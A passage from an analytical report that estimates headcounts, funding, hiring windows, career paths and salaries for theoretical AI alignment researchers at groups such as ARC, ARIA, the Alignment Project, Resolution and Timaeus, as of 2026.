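| Small groups and personal grants | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5–25 |
| **Total** | **25** | **70** | **177** | **29–180** |

The count in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) row is the most certain, because ARC names its five full-time researchers. Temporary members, up to three at a time, could add three person-years.

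The figures in ARIA's row are much less certain. Secondary reports give a total of £3.5m for all 22 theory grants. But Dalrymple's 2024 call for proposals offered up to £3.5m for the first year alone, with 10 to 16 awards expected, so some reports may have mistaken the first-year limit for the total. The low and middle figures are based on a total of £3.5m spread over three and a half years. The high figure is based on spending of £3.5m every year. All three are adjusted for the seven projects that had closed by August 2026.

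The high case is hard to reconcile with ARIA's budget, because three and a half years at that rate would cost about £12m and bring the programme's known awards to about £66m, more than the £59m it has. The high case could still be right if part of the £18m that ARIA moved to tooling went to theory grants.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the Alignment Project. The low figure comes from assuming that its 60 grants share only the original £15m and that 15% of this pays for theory. The high figure comes from assuming that they share the full £27m and that half pays for theory, which was the proportion among the eight awards with public descriptions. The middle figure uses a quarter of £27m. All three spread the money over two years.

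For both funders, the assumed cost of a person-year is £125,000 in the low case, £100,000 in the middle one and £80,000 in the high one. The low case also assumes that a third of the paid time goes to professors working occasional days and to contracts of under a year. The person-year costs can be roughly checked against the Alignment Project grant in Tübingen, which pays five people for two years. AISI awarded at most £1m per grant in 2025, so that grant costs at most £100,000 per person-year.

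The estimates in the remaining rows are closer to guesswork. Resolution's low figure covers three founders with a record of theoretical work: Irving, Daniel Murfet and Jacob Pfau. Its high figure is based on an assumed staff of 40, half of them theorists. Google DeepMind's low figure covers Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, who proved the 2023 debate theorem with Irving but did not leave with him.

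Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates the staff working on each research agenda, and the table's figures for LawZero and the small groups are based on those estimates. The review lists one to ten people for LawZero's kind of system, and the table assumes that at most half of them are theorists. The range is the same for each of five small agendas, such as natural abstractions and the theory of agents that modify themselves. For these, the low figure counts one person per agenda, and the high figure is half the combined maximum of 50 because some people are listed more than once. John Wentworth and David Lorell, for example, appear under two of the five. The high figure also allows for a few posts elsewhere, such as the full-time research jobs that Principles of Intelligence has advertised.

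The estimates span a sevenfold range, and the middle figure of 70 is not directly comparable with the eight people counted at the end of 2023, because that count included only people named in published documents. The same method gives 13 at the end of 2026: five at ARC, three at CORAL, three at Resolution and two at Google DeepMind. Some of the 13 were already doing this work in 2023 but do not appear in the documents used for the earlier count. The rest of the apparent growth consists mainly of postdocs inferred from the size of a grant, and the project list for Dalrymple's programme gives no headcounts for checking that inference.

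The table also leaves out university theorists whose safety money comes from other sources, including most fellowships at places like CHAI. It leaves out ARIA's software builders too, because ARIA pays them mainly to write programs. Their £14.2m would fund about 60 full-time positions at £100,000 a year each. Adding them and the 16 to 32 people on the cybersecurity projects would more than double the middle estimate, but the total would then count formal-methods jobs rather than alignment theory jobs.

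### Where the same money or person could count twice

The UK AI Security Institute names ARIA among the first backers of the Alignment Project. If ARIA's contribution came out of its £59m, adding that sum to the fund's £27m would count the contribution twice. The table therefore lists money under the programme that pays it to a research team. ARIA's row covers only the theory strand, and the Alignment Project's row includes ARIA's contribution to the joint fund.

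CORAL is harder to count because part of its funding probably comes from the Alignment Project. The low and middle cases assume that the Alignment Project's row already includes the whole CORAL team, so they add nobody. Only the high case counts CORAL's three researchers separately.

The same person can be listed on several projects, as Owen Lynch and Matteo Capucci are in ARIA's programme, so adding up the names on each team would count both men twice. Dividing the funding by the cost of a person-year avoids this double counting but doesn't identify the people.

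Adding Resolution's staff to Arb Research's estimates would also count three people twice. Arb estimated that five to ten people work on AISI's asymptotic guarantees agenda, which seeks proofs that a safety method works given enough data, training and computing power. It estimated 10 to 50 for the research area in which Timaeus is the best-known group. Irving and Pfau are listed under AISI's agenda and Murfet under Timaeus's, but all three are also on Resolution's staff.

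### How small the group is beside the rest of the field

A 2025 tally found 604 full-time equivalents at 67 active technical AI safety organisations, about twice the compiler's 2022 estimate of around 300. The compiler guessed the figure for each organisation from team pages, LinkedIn and publications. Readers pointed out that one organisation was listed twice, with 10 people and with 40, and that Google DeepMind's safety team was probably larger than the 30 listed. Another reader noted that revisions had always been upward, and suggested that the tally might still be missing a third to a half of the field.

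At its growth rate of 21% a year, the tally would rise from 604 to about 730 in 2026. Seventy theorists would be roughly 10% of that total, with a full range of 3% to 24%. This probably overstates theorists' share, because a tally of organisations can easily miss a postdoc in a mathematics department, so the 70 may include many people missing from the 730.

The eight agendas that Arb Research lists under "Theory" with a staff estimate add up to between 14 and 73 people. Eight kinds of model evaluation, such as tests for deception or dangerous biological knowledge, add up to at least 221 at the low end and 470 at the high end. Between 6 and 16 times as many people therefore seem to work on testing models as on theory. Arb Research estimates that a further 500 or more people work on training models to behave better, mostly at AI companies, though it says this is true only "in some sense".

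These sums are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and gave no number for debate or for agent foundations, a mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are. Many people also work on several agendas. Adding Arb's estimate of 10 to 100 people for guaranteed-safe AI, the category that includes ARIA's programme, makes the theory total 24 to 173, close to the table's 25 to 177. But two ranges this wide can easily agree by chance, and the table takes some of its smaller rows from the same review.

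Experimental work grew faster largely because AI companies pay for it themselves and each new model gives researchers something else to test.

Mathematical training is also useful in experimental jobs, so a mathematician who can program well has many more vacancies to choose from than one who only proves theorems. In January 2026, Timaeus wanted research scientists with a strong mathematical background, but their main duty was to run experiments on networks with between hundreds and tens of billions of parameters. Applicants needed a deep understanding of machine learning, though not of singular learning theory. Under the rule used here, this is not a theorist's post, even though Timaeus's research grew out of pure mathematics.

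### Openings, closures and end dates

Timaeus was one of the few employers to appear between ARC's first two hiring rounds and ARIA's programme. According to *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), it began as a remote organisation that did research and trained researchers. The timeline shows it with the other openings and closures that matter most to theorists.

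| Date | Opened | Closed or paused |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | ARC's first hiring round | |
| November 2022 | | FTX Future Fund, which was to pay for a mathematician on Kosoy's agenda |
| June 2023 | ARC's second round | |
| October 2023 | Timaeus | |
| January 2024 | | ARC pauses hiring |
| April–June 2024 | ARIA's theory call, April 11 to May 28 | Future of Humanity Institute; MIRI's theory team |
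| Early 2025 | Open Philanthropy's $40m call, to April 15 | ARC pauses again in April |
| July–September 2025 | Alignment Project, July 30 to September 10 | |
| November 2025 | ARC is hiring again | ARIA cancels its £18m award |
| February 2026 | AISI announces 60 grants | |
| June 2026 | Resolution, with a hiring round soon after | |
| August 2026 | | AISI says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely |

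Many of these openings were brief. ARIA's theory call was open for less than seven weeks, and the Alignment Project's only round was open for six weeks. The UK AI Security Institute planned to finish its first assessment a week after the deadline, although more than 800 teams had applied. A mathematician who became interested in October 2025 had missed both calls and would have had to find an employer or join someone else's funded project.

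There were also long gaps between openings. After ARIA's call closed in May 2024, the table shows only one possible opening before Open Philanthropy's call in early 2025. It was at ARC, which resumed hiring at some point before pausing again in April. Personal grants and university vacancies continued throughout, but getting one depends more on already knowing a funder or a professor.

The posts' end dates are closer together than their opening dates. ARIA's theory grants, which fund seven people in the middle estimate, finish by the end of 2027. Alignment Project grants usually last 6 to 24 months, and AISI announced the winners in February 2026, so the longest grants should end around spring 2028. If all 34 of the project's theorists have two-year grants, 41 of the 70 posts come up for renewal between August 2027 and spring 2028. If the grant lengths are spread evenly between 6 and 24 months,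 only about 11 of the 34 come up in that period, for a total of 18 posts, and the other 23 or so theorists will need new money sooner.

The staff of ARC and Resolution don't depend on these deadlines. If Resolution grows as fast as it plans, it could be hiring theorists just as the grants expire. It may not want ARIA's category theorists, though, because work on debate and singular learning theory mainly requires other skills.

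### Eight career paths

Personal pages and announcements make it possible to follow some people from post to post.

| Person | Path | Change in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, AISI, Resolution | Added research leadership and grant-making; still works on alignment |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, ARC, US AI Safety Institute, ARC | Left theory for government and came back |
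| Daniel Murfet | Tenured academic, Timaeus, Resolution | Applied singular learning theory to alignment |
| Jacob Pfau | AISI, Resolution | Little visible change |
| Mike Winer | Physics postdoc, ARC | From statistical physics to neural networks |
| Vanessa Kosoy | ALTER, then CORAL | Same agenda under a series of funders |
| Abram Demski | MIRI, then personal grants | Similar questions, without an employer |
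| George Robinson | ARC, then independent | Same research, with plans for a London group |

Three of the eight, Irving, Murfet and Pfau, now work at Resolution and are among its founders. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving calls AISI his favourite job to date and says he was leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area. He agreed in December 2023 to join AISI and started in April 2024, so he stayed for about two years.

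Murfet gave up the most security. According to Resolution, he left a tenured position to develop singular learning theory for alignment. He became head of research at Timaeus, whose contracts with new staff could last as little as six months. His move shows that an established mathematician may accept a large risk for this work. It is weaker evidence of what a postdoc could do, because a professor with his record would have a better chance of finding another academic job if the plan failed.

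Christiano moved between sectors more than anyone else in the table. He earned a doctorate in statistical learning theory at UC Berkeley and ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team before founding ARC. He then became technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, where he is still an adviser. He could return to theory partly because ARC still existed, and few of his colleagues could count on having an organisation of their own to return to.

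People do change employers, but in these cases they usually continue the same research. Nobody in the table left one established theory group to work on another's agenda, for instance by moving from ARC's estimation problems to CORAL's learning theory. Kosoy kept the same agenda while her funders and organisation changed, and Robinson wanted to continue ARC's research outside ARC. Resolution may be the first exception if its complexity theorists and singular learning theorists begin to work on each other's problems.

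None of the eight went back to an ordinary academic career or switched mainly to experiments. This is weak evidence that such moves are rare, because people who leave a field seldom write publicly about it. Gergely Szucs left CORAL for something unrelated to mathematics or alignment, and his departure is publicly known only from a former colleague's funding update. The postdocs on ARIA's grants are even harder to follow, because most could return to logic or verification without anyone outside their department noticing.

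Arb Research's 2025 review associates five people with ARC's agenda, but only two of them, Jacob Hilton and Victor Lecomte, were still on ARC's staff list in September 2026. Departures may therefore create more vacancies at ARC than its slow growth suggests, though some of those who left may have been visitors.

Theorists can also move into directing or advising a funder, as Agustín Martínez Suñé did when he moved from Oxford to ARIA. The programme's two directors took different routes, Dalrymple having been a software engineer at Twitter and a co-inventor of the cryptocurrency Filecoin, and Nora Ammann having founded Principles of Intelligence. There are very few such jobs, and although they require people who can judge a proof or a research plan, those who hold them spend their time on other people's theorems.

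Moves by senior people can affect theorists who stay where they are. AISI's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, which had grown to £30m according to Resolution's founders. In June, Irving and at least two colleagues left to found Resolution, and by August AISI no longer expected to hold the second round it had planned for that summer. The timing doesn't prove that the departures contributed to this, but if they did, they helped close the largest public call for other theorists while creating jobs at Resolution.

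### What the posts pay

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) advertised salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 in 2025, a wider and higher range than any other theory employer has published. Even the bottom of that range, about £112,000, is more than the £100,000 assumed above for the full cost of a postdoc at a British university, which includes more than salary. A theorist who left a British postdoc for ARC could therefore expect a large pay rise, though Berkeley's housing costs would offset some of it.

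Timaeus paid less and offered shorter commitments. Its January 2026 contracts paid $50 to $100 an hour, or $104,000 to $208,000 for a year of 2,080 hours. Those rates included a premium of about 30% to make up for the lack of health insurance and paid leave. Without the premium, the range was $80,000 to $160,000 a year. Each job depended on a particular grant lasting six months to a year, and Timaeus could not promise anything longer until it had more funding.

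By spring, Timaeus was advertising pay of up to $200,000, including a 25% bonus for working at one of its three hubs. Without the bonus, the maximum was $160,000, the same as in January. Pay had therefore risen only for people willing to live in Berkeley, Melbourne or London.

Resolution says it pays well above the norms for non-profits and universities, but accepts that it won't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. Those shares could matter more than salary to someone choosing between Resolution and an AI company, since shares in a fast-growing company may become worth far more than several years of pay. They may also turn out to be worth little, and staff can't always sell them when they want to.

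Resolution and ARC both have offices in Berkeley and look for people with strong mathematics, so ARC now has a well-funded neighbour that can make offers to the same candidates. ARC has advertised the same pay range since 2022, and its next advert will be the first chance to see whether Resolution's presence has changed it.
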